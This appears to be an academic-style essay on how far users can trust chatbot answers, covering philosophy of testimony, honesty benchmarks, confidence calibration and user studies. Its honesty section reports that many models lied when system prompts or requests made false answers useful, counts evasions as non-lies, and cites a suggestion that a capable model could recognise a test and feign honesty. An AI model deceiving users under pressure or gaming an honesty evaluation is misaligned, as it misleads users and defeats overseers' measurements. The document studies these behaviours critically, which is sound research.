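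Even if a model had a belief, its statement would be sincere only if it expressed that belief. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that we can think a parrot's brain represents things without thinking that the parrot means anything by its words. Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that a model's output is more closely linked to its inner state than a parrot's words are. But they tested how models handle single statements, and models may produce a paragraph of medical advice differently.

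### What a chatbot does when it answers

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) compare two airport announcements of a gate number, one made by an employee and the other by a computer. Passengers learn where to go from both, in what seems to be the same way. Freiman and Miller call the computer's announcement quasi-testimony. A machine gives quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to produce verbal output that people find sufficiently like testimony, and if that output conforms to a standard close to the one for human testimony.

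Freiman and Miller considered a stricter test, on which a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. Philip Nickel, who proposed a version of this test, thinks that some machines pass it, because a designer can deliberately program a machine to depart from the truth. A call centre's system may tell a caller that he is third in line because its designers think that number will stop him hanging up. Carmakers design speedometers to read high. These machines have no beliefs, but their designers do, and a user can sensibly wonder whether the designers are being honest with him. Freiman and Miller rejected the test because it would exclude simple scripted messages like the gate announcement.

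In 2020, Freiman and Miller listed several ways in which machines differed from human speakers. Machines didn't joke and couldn't leave their scripts. They made mistakes no person would make, as when a computer charged a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol, and they had no moral worth. Chatbots now joke and change the subject without a script, and Freiman and Miller had said that such changes would require them to rethink their concept of quasi-testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) proposes the concept of "AI-testimony" instead. This is output that states something, that a system generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that people perceive as similar to a human's. The new concept fits chatbots better, but its conditions leave out the standard that quasi-testimony had to meet, so a statement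 about a court case the chatbot made up would qualify as easily as one about a real case.

The main objection to both concepts is that nobody is accountable for what the machine says. Freiman and Miller discuss a version they credit to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. The makers of a thermometer may vouch for its general accuracy, but they haven't vouched for a particular reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller reply that people also pass on messages without vouching for the content. In their example, a police constable asks after his wife through a paperboy and two neighbours, and her answer that she's fine comes back the same way. The paperboy is accountable only for passing the message on correctly. That is true, but the constable's wife vouched for the content, and there may be no one who does so when a chatbot composes an answer about warfarin.

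*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) concludes that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. It is hard to see why this should hold when the belief rests on a measured rate of accuracy. If a test showed that 95% of a chatbot's answers on drug interactions were true, that result would be just as good evidence if the company disclaimed all responsibility. A company that accepts responsibility may check its product more carefully, in which case its acceptance is some evidence of accuracy.

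Mallory also thinks that we can gain knowledge from chatbots through quasi-testimony, but on his view their sentences literally mean nothing. According to the leading theories of meaning, a speaker's words mean something because she intends to communicate, because she follows conventions she could have broken, or because her words have the right causal connection to things in the world. Mallory thinks chatbots meet none of these conditions. He argues that people still treat the answers as meaningful because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can talk. An actor can use a banana as a dagger to stab Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and text can likewise serve as speech in a game even if no one meant anything by it.

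Mallory's main example is ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had worked on the program for months while his secretary watched. He was startled when she began talking to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He put this down to delusion. Mallory thinks she was playing along, since a person can imagine a program is listening while believing it is not.

Make-believe can also teach people facts. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find it on a map by imagining a boot. The pretence works because Italy has roughly that shape. Mallory holds that chatbots can give us knowledge much as scientific instruments and models do.

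Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since it makes the chatbot simply a more effective prop. They think a chatbot is closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance. Another possible objection, that the man on warfarin isn't pretending anything when he asks about ibuprofen, is not decisive, because a traveller who finds Crotone by thinking of Italy as a boot needn't notice any pretence either.

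Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them with a toddler who says "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today. It isn't clear that she has asserted anything. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and has others only in part. Chatbots have a different mix of abilities. They can state, ask, warn and pretend, and they can defend or withdraw a claim. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility would be bad for her, and they see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. Williams and Bayne take such shortcomings to show that a chatbot's capacity for assertion is incomplete rather than absent.

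Opponents of Williams and Bayne can reply that nobody partly asserts something. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, put asserting in the same class as promising and betting, which don't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that children acquire the capacity to assert gradually. They are probably right about the capacity, but someone with half the abilities needed to bet may not be betting at all. Marsili suggests in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that the dispute persists because people mean different things by "assertion", and a machine's sentences satisfy those definitions to different degrees.

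### Whether a hearer needs a cooperative speaker

Almotahari considers the reply that a speaker's beliefs and intentions may make no difference to how hearers learn from her. It may matter only that her sentences come reliably from some state that carries the information, whether or not that state counts as a belief. If so, much of this debate would be unimportant.

Almotahari thinks this is wrong about people. A successful conversation is a joint project in which the speaker considers what the hearer wants to find out and tries to get it right for him. Almotahari calls this disposition "discursive respect". If a hearer discovers that the speaker lacked it, he loses some of his justification for believing what she said.

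Almotahari argues that chatbots lack discursive respect for us, since we owe them none in return. In a joint project, someone who receives this kind of respect ought to return it. You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk off while he is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still producing its answer.

This test has a problem because what we owe something may depend on whether it can be harmed. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes. But a being that nothing could harm might still carefully consider what you wanted to know, and his test would wrongly imply that it didn't.

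His conclusion is also limited to how knowledge passes between people when a conversation goes as it should. He allows that a hearer can learn from an uncooperative speaker if the hearer has independent evidence that what she says is reliable, and he suggests that models may pass on knowledge roughly as macaques do, by reliable signalling. A monkey can learn from an alarm call that a leopard is near even if the monkey that called doesn't respect it.

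A chatbot's lack of intentions therefore affects what kind of evidence a user needs, but he can still learn from its answers. He may miss useful advice, though. A cooperative pharmacist who heard the man's question would realise that he was in pain, warn him off ibuprofen and tell him what he could take instead. A source that took no account of his purpose could answer accurately without mentioning an alternative.

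### Kinds of trust that suit a tool

In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado (2022) argues that AI can merit only epistemic trust, which is trust in something purely for its capacity to provide information. His premise, which he defends in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2022), is that people design and use AI mainly to extend what they can know. He concludes that we shouldn't model trust in AI on trust in a medicine or in the people who care for us when we are ill. He leaves open whether AI deserves even epistemic trust.

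Alvarado mentions Ryan's rival view that trust which assumes nothing about motives is merely reliance. This dispute is mostly about the word "trust". *Keep Trusting* observes that people happily say they trust their scale and rely on their cardiologist. The premise that chatbots mainly provide information is more open to challenge. Williams and Bayne note that many millions of people relate to chatbots as friends and romantic partners, and information may not be the main thing these people get from them. But even they sometimes ask a factual question, and then they need to assess the chatbot's capacity to provide information.

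Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust in which people stop questioning a thing rather than assess it. A climber who trusts her rope has put its reliability out of her mind, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists. Followers of Baier will object that a rope can't betray anyone, but Nguyen's description fits how people treat tools they use every day. A person can have this kind of trust without alethic trust, or alethic trust without it. For example, one user might give a chatbot's answers a 0.95 probability of being true and still check them, while another might have stopped checking months ago without ever having considered how often they are true.

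### Right 99 times in 100 and still unsafe

In another argument, Pritchard accepts that chatbots are generally accurate but claims that they do not deserve even the kind of trust we place in objects.

Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A thrill seeker who dangles from a penthouse and doesn't fall has survived, but his survival wasn't safe, because he could easily have lost his grip. To distinguish safety from probability, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, but each time it opens, it could easily have failed. Pritchard thinks that nobody should trust such a parachute, and he concludes that trustworthiness requires safety.

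Pritchard next argues that knowledge also requires safety. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket has lost, only because the odds against it were enormous. Your belief is almost certainly true, but on his view you don't know it, since only a few coloured balls had to fall differently for you to have won. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

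Pritchard says that because chatbots are indifferent to truth, they can easily produce false answers in surprising places, even though most of their answers are true. This makes them an unsafe source. On this view, someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot made it doesn't know it, even if it happens to be true.

The parachute example supports this argument less well than it seems to. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is terrible whether or not it nearly fails on the other 99, so our reluctance to use it may have nothing to do with near misses. Pritchard says that parachutists carry a reserve for safety, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve also makes total failure less likely. If each parachute fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000.

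The lottery separates safety from probability more clearly, and it shows why the argument doesn't directly apply to alethic trust. Suppose one ticket in ten million wins and the newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. People who conclude from the odds alone that their ticket lost will be wrong less often than the newspaper is. If Pritchard is right that only the newspaper gives them knowledge, knowing something is different from having good reason to give it a very high probability. Alethic trust is a probability. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time on a certain kind of question, and a user can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, he should give an answer of that kind a probability of 0.99, even if the chatbot only narrowly avoided a mistake.

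Pritchard says you would be appalled if someone tore up your lottery ticket because of the long odds, and he thinks this is because the person didn't know that the ticket had lost. But tearing it up gains nothing and might cost you a fortune, which is reason enough not to do it, however probable it is that the ticket lost.

Safety can still matter indirectly. Suppose two batches of parachutes each open 99% of the time in tests. Every parachute in the first batch nearly jams, while in the second, one in 100 was sewn shut at the factory and the rest open perfectly. A jumper who picks at random faces the same risk with either batch in conditions like those of the tests, but on a freezing day, many parachutes in the first batch might fail. Similarly, a fragile chatbot's measured accuracy is less likely to hold when a user words his question differently from the questions in the test.

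So it matters whether current chatbots are fragile, and Pritchard's evidence doesn't establish that they are. He cites work on hallucinations and a 2019 paper, which predates ChatGPT, showing that changes to an image too slight for the human eye can lead a system to misdescribe it. Hallucinations show that chatbots are sometimes wrong, but not that their correct answers could easily have been wrong. Chatbots might be more like the batch in which a few parachutes are sewn shut.

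A fairer test would look at what could easily have been different for a particular user. The man with the bad back takes warfarin, so he would probably not have asked about another drug. But he could easily have phrased his question differently, and the chatbot's reply could have been worded differently. If the substance of the answer would have stayed the same either way, it was safe in the sense that matters to him.

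The evidence is mixed on whether a model's good answers are lucky. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that repeated answers from one model have very similar errors, which suggests that they usually aren't. But when Ding shuffled the order of the answer options, the models' accuracy fell. The models in these studies were small or are now old, and none of the questions resembled Pritchard's. Fragility probably also varies with the question, so a chatbot might be consistent on a well-known drug interaction and erratic on an obscure one. If so, Pritchard's verdict on generative AI as a whole is too sweeping.

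His position is more limited than his title suggests. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check what it tells them, and he objects only to believing something just because a chatbot said it. He also grants that developers might one day make AI safe enough to trust as an object.

### What a user can take from each position

The man on warfarin only wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. If Pritchard or Mallory is right, the model has no sincerity for him to rely on, so he needs only its accuracy on questions like his. The claim that chatbots produce bullshit has the same consequence. In either case, he shouldn't trust an answer more because it sounds frank. Mallory's comparison with instruments suggests judging the chatbot by how well its answers have matched the facts where someone has checked.

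Freiman and Miller's account gives the man a reason to consider what standard the company behind the chatbot holds its answers to, and whether the company would gain from a false one, as the call centre does. Almotahari's view implies that he should treat the answer as a signal, believe it as far as the record of such signals warrants, and ask separately about anything it may have left out. For Alvarado, the chatbot's goodwill is the wrong thing to assess. Nguyen's account suggests a risk, since a user who has stopped questioning a chatbot will not lower his estimate of its accuracy when that accuracy falls. Pritchard's safety argument doesn't change the man's estimate, but it does give him a reason to reword the question and ask again, and to ring a pharmacist before he acts on a reassuring answer.

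Only Williams and Bayne allow something like the model's own sincerity to count as evidence. If a model has belief-like states and its answers sometimes depart from them, it would help to know whether a particular answer did, though how much depends on how often those states are correct. A user can't see these states, but researchers can measure some of them.

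## What a model's honesty and stated confidence reveal about its accuracy

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, just as Fricker's sincere and competent speaker must be right. In practice these properties come in degrees, so the paper counts a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

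They think that standards for AI should demand truthfulness rather than honesty. An inspector can check a statement's truth against the facts, but to check its honesty he has to know what the system believes, and it isn't clear that every system has beliefs. A developer who wanted to sell a lying product could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could prove it was dishonest. It may also be unclear whose beliefs count. If a company hides a fault from its spokeswoman, she can sincerely deny it exists, and an AI system assembled from many parts might mislead people in the same way.

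Evans and colleagues object that training can lead a model to state falsehoods honestly. Suppose a painkiller company rewards its chatbot for telling customers that ibuprofen is always safe, and penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe. The chatbot can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that ibuprofen is always safe, which they call strategic delusion. It would then pass a perfect test of honesty but still wrongly tell a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for him.

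They also say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This seems right for a system that talks about everything, since it could hardly get so much right while believing otherwise. The claim is less obvious for a system with a narrow job. Lackey's creationist teacher is truthful about evolution because she teaches from accurate notes, and a chatbot that repeats an official leaflet could be truthful for the same reason.

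Often nobody knows whether a statement is true, so a standard of truthfulness can't always be applied. Evans and colleagues therefore propose to penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. A chatbot would be negligent if it called ibuprofen safe with warfarin, because the danger is well documented, but not if it repeated a medical consensus that later research overturned.

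Alethic trust is an estimate of how often a model's statements are true, so a user who knew this rate for his own situation could ignore the model's honesty. But honesty matters because researchers usually measure accuracy with neutral questions, and the model may answer differently when someone has given it a reason to.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief.

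They also give the model a human-written "pressure prompt" in which a false statement would be useful, such as a request for a press statement or a grant proposal. A second language model records which answer, if any, each reply commits to. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the facts. A chatbot that has learned amateurs' mistaken opinions about ibuprofen and repeats them under pressure therefore scores as honest but inaccurate.

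Most of the 30 models lied often under pressure. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. None of the leading models was openly honest on more than 46%. Replies that were neither honest nor lies were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. Yet the most capable models tended to be over 70% accurate when asked neutrally, so anyone judging them by neutral questions alone would have greatly overestimated their truthfulness under pressure.

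Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark*, the team said it was confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not confident that it declines. The scoring may explain part of the decline, because smaller models contradict themselves more often on neutral questions, and the benchmark can't count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief.

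Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o replied, Ren and colleagues also tried to take it out of its role and asked whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They conclude that the model acknowledges its lies, but a model that answers differently when it is no longer under pressure would produce much the same result.

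Pritchard would deny that any of this measures lying, since he thinks chatbots believe nothing. Ren and colleagues don't try to settle whether chatbots have beliefs, and by "belief" they mean only a consistent answer given without pressure. Even if Pritchard is right, their figures measure how often a model's answer changes when someone has an interest in changing it, which users need to know.

How much a poor score matters to a user depends on who is pressuring the model. In some test items, the user himself asks for disinformation, so a model that writes it deceives the public but not him. In others, the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives the model, which users normally don't see) supplies the true facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. These items resemble the painkiller seller's chatbot and make up 27% of the benchmark's private items. A poor score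 is therefore a good reason to doubt a seller's chatbot, but a weaker reason to doubt a neutral chatbot that the man consults about his back. In the formula that splits truth by sincerity, a poor score lowers s mainly where somebody gains from a false answer.

Instructions can also make a model more honest. When Ren and colleagues added a line telling two older Llama models to be honest and truthful, the models' honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Altering the models' internal activity to favour honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, but the models still lied under both methods.

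### High scores and evasive answers

Newer models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private items, the top scores are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without such reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 60%. A forum post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, disagrees with Ren and colleagues about the trend. Its author admits that the correlation is not very strong and rests on a single benchmark, and that a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and pretend to be honest.

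The leaderboard score is the share of items on which a model did not lie, so evasive replies count toward it. Scale Labs reports that about 25% to 35% of replies were evasive or came from models with no clear belief. If a model scored 96% and 30% of its replies were of these kinds, it told the truth outright on only 66% of the items. *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticizes the score because a model could raise it by becoming more evasive or less consistent. Evans and colleagues had noticed the same problem with their own definitions, which a system can satisfy perfectly by saying nothing.

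In a comment on *The MASK Benchmark*, its makers defended the scoring by arguing that a model that always evades questions tells no outright lies. They conceded that this scoring also counts lies of omission as evasion. A painkiller seller's chatbot that changed the subject whenever a customer mentioned warfarin would therefore get a perfect score. An evasive answer is less dangerous to the customer than a false one, provided the customer notices the evasion.

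Honesty scores still vary widely in reports from 2026, although the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a MASK honesty score of about 45% for Code World Model, which is built for programming, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK's public items on 12 models, and GPT-5 scored high. But in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.43 for honesty there. The tests were in different languages and may have defined honesty differently, so a claim that a model is "honest" means little without the name of the test.

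In the Dutch evaluation, the most honest model was not the most accurate, which supports measuring honesty and accuracy separately.

### What "I am 90% sure" is worth

A chatbot's answers can also include statements about its own reliability. Its reply to the man on warfarin might be, "I am 90% sure that you should not take ibuprofen." The 90% is its expressed confidence. Its internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer, which researchers estimate from the probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text it produces) or from repeated sampling. The man sees only the expressed figure, and he wants to know how often answers with a similar figure are true.

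Language models' answers are correct less often than their stated confidence suggests, at least on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, six sets of questions on science, logic, reading passages and other subjects. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

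The size of the error depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, 59% of which they solved, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions. To vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They calculated the true probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%; for guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92%.

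Psychologists find the same pattern in people, probably because confidence falls too little as questions get harder. Subtracting nine points from every confidence level a chatbot states would therefore correct the average but still be wrong for most questions. The man has some reason to think his question is easy for a model, because the interaction is well known. If it is, "90% sure" may even be too low. If he asked about an obscure herbal remedy, 90% could be far too high.

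How much a stated probability reveals also depends on the model. On the life-expectancy task, the correlation between claimed and true probabilities averaged 0.94 for models that reason at length before they answer, but only 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3, a non-reasoning model, claimed 80% confidence on average when the true figure was 53%. The non-reasoning models also gave a multiple of five 91% of the time, so a figure of 90% from one of them may be no more exact than "fairly sure".

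A model can be overconfident in this way and still be sincere. Michael and colleagues compared the confidence that GPT-4o and two Llama models stated with the token probabilities of their answers, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. This gives no sign that the models were claiming more confidence than they had, and they seem to have been honestly mistaken. The comparison is imperfect, because the models had often named their answer while reasoning, which raises the probability of repeating it.

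### Confidence in an answer because it is the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six openly available models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer, either by the model itself or by the user. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

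The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, it ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, it was 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. If flattering the user were the main influence, the models should have been more confident in the user's answers.

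Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the average total was between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting them as the user's lowered the average total to between 135% and 243%, which was still far too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest improving a model's calibration without retraining by presenting its answer as though the user had written it, then asking for a confidence estimate. A user could do this by copying the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct. The method improved calibration in the main experiment, but three-quarters of the answers there were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all answers would have done the same. The method also improved calibration on average for mathematics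 problems and questions without listed options, which is stronger evidence that it works. It doesn't necessarily help users tell true answers from false ones, because the researchers saw no clear difference in how it affected confidence in correct and incorrect answers.

When a chatbot gives an answer and adds "I am 90% sure", the figure is that high partly because the answer is its own. A second opinion from the same model would still share many of its errors, but might come with a lower figure.

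### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), of Google DeepMind, doubts that the confidence models state is mainly an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, he had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. He then showed each model its answer and had it choose between committing to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, and abstaining by replying "I don't know". He told the models about this choice only after they had stated their confidence.

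Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and they predicted the choice about as well as they predicted correctness.

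This gap alone would not show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 60%, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly, however poorly it predicts whether its answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated figures everything they shared with token probabilities. What was left still predicted whether the model would abstain (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether it was right (0.49). In one model, Gemma 4, he also found internal activity just after the answer that predicted the later choice very well and correctness much less well. Altering activity related specifically to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

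These results could also mean that the leftover part of a model's confidence is a sincere but bad opinion about correctness. A model that misjudges how likely it is to be right will probably make the same misjudgment when it decides whether to commit. Kumaran allows that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence.

The man can draw nearly the same conclusion on either reading. From "I am 90% sure", he can infer that the chatbot will probably stand by its answer, but the statement is weaker evidence that the answer is true. At an AUROC of 0.6, a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about six times in ten. Token probabilities would often be a better guide for models that don't reason first, but people who use a chatbot rarely see them. For reasoning models, token probabilities were not consistently better, and stated confidence was the better guide in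 four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make.

### What developers promise

Two companies have published documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times, including in 2025. Both contain commitments about honesty, which fall under different headings here:

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
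|---|---|---|
| **Sincerity** | Claude should not lie, even to be kind, or create false impressions with technically true statements. It should be open about how confident it is. | By default, the assistant should not deliberately say untrue things or hold back information that would change the user's understanding. |
| **Calibration** | Claude's confidence should be well calibrated. | The assistant should express uncertainty where it would affect what the user does. |
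| **Accuracy** | Claude should follow the evidence when it forms a view. | The assistant should avoid errors of fact and reasoning. |

These are aims for the models' behaviour, and neither company guarantees that a given answer is true. The promises of sincerity are the most detailed, but Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, not role-play or persuasive essays that a user has asked for. Some of what MASK counts as lying might therefore fall outside those rules. Still, models from both companies often lied when Ren and colleagues put them under pressure, so insincerity is a practical possibility.

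A model can be sincere about its confidence without being calibrated. If it reports 90% because its internal confidence is 90%, it is sincere even if only 70% of such answers are true. A developer who promises calibration has to compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers are true. The training that turns a model into a chatbot tends to make calibration worse. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1.

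Users can seldom find out how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports give results on dozens of tests, but none gives a figure for calibration, although OpenAI did discuss it in its report on GPT-4. Many of those tests also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. A developer could publish how often its model's answers are right when the model states 90% confidence, and users could then rely on that rate instead of the stated confidence.

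## How closely users' estimates match the accuracy of models

To find out whether users' alethic trust is well placed, researchers need users' estimates of how likely each of a model's answers is to be true, and a record of which ones were. The model's internal confidence in the same answers is also useful, because it suggests how well users could have done. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected all three in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They found that users were less well calibrated than the model (the "calibration gap") and worse at telling its true answers from its false ones (the "discrimination gap").

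### Users' probabilities and the model's own

In the experiments, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test with 57 subjects from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They then selected 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini, so that the model's confidence in each set ranged from near-guessing to near-certainty.

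The participants were 301 native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions, along with the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer of their own. Most probably knew little about the subjects, so their estimates come close to measuring alethic trust rather than their own knowledge.

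In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. The last row for each measure below comes from a later experiment, in which the wording of each explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
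| Users, matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Users, matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, mainly because users gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. For GPT-4o mini, which was tested on trivia questions, the gap was only 0.024, so users were nearly as well calibrated as the model. Steyvers and colleagues write that users still overestimated all three models. These figures may understate individual users' errors. The researchers had too few ratings from each person to calculate separate errors, so they pooled everyone's ratings, and one person's overconfidence could cancel another's underconfidence.

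The discrimination gap was wide for all three models. Users gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only about six times in ten, compared with about three times in four for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were more likely to be wrong, but most of it didn't reach the people reading the explanations.

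Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may favour explanations that are too convincing. Second, once a model has given an answer, it may write whatever text best fits that answer. The second reason is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The design of the experiment may also have contributed. The researchers gave each model its answer back and asked for an explanation, which encourages the model to argue for the answer even when its internal confidence is 0.4.

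### Longer explanations and matched ones

A second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Users' confidence closely followed how sure the model said it was. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although length was almost no guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The longer explanations didn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

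In this experiment, wording such as "I am sure" was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where they happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" where internal confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. Users' calibration error on the remaining ratings was 0.150, down from 0.264 with default explanations, and their AUROC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the same filtering produced similar improvements.

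UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, announced that "with some tweaks" models could be trained to give explanations that help users distinguish fact from fiction. The researchers didn't train a model in these experiments, though, and no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence throughout. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, a little over half the improvement in the table. A real system might do better, since users who noticed that "not sure" reflected the model's confidence would have a reason to pay more attention to it.

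Matched explanations improved people's probability estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right and the model got 52%. When participants across the experiments overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. A user's alethic trust could become much more accurate without any change in her reliance. If she thinks that option C has a 40% chance of being correct and has no idea about the other three, she should still choose C, because the others average only 20%. Outside an experiment, she could also look the answer up, so knowing that the model was probably wrong would help.

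### How the choice of questions affects the result

Some of the overconfidence comes from how Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately included many on which its confidence was low. A participant who had learned that chatbots get 85% of trivia questions right, and so rated every answer 85% likely to be correct, would be perfectly calibrated in ordinary use but overconfident by 22 points in the experiment.

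However, the selection of questions can't fully explain users' calibration error. PaLM 2 got 51% of all the MMLU questions right and 50% of the selected ones, so the selected questions were barely harder for it, yet its users had the largest calibration error of the three groups. (GPT-3.5 was in between, with 63% and 55%.) Harder questions alone also wouldn't make people give false answers almost the same probabilities as true ones.

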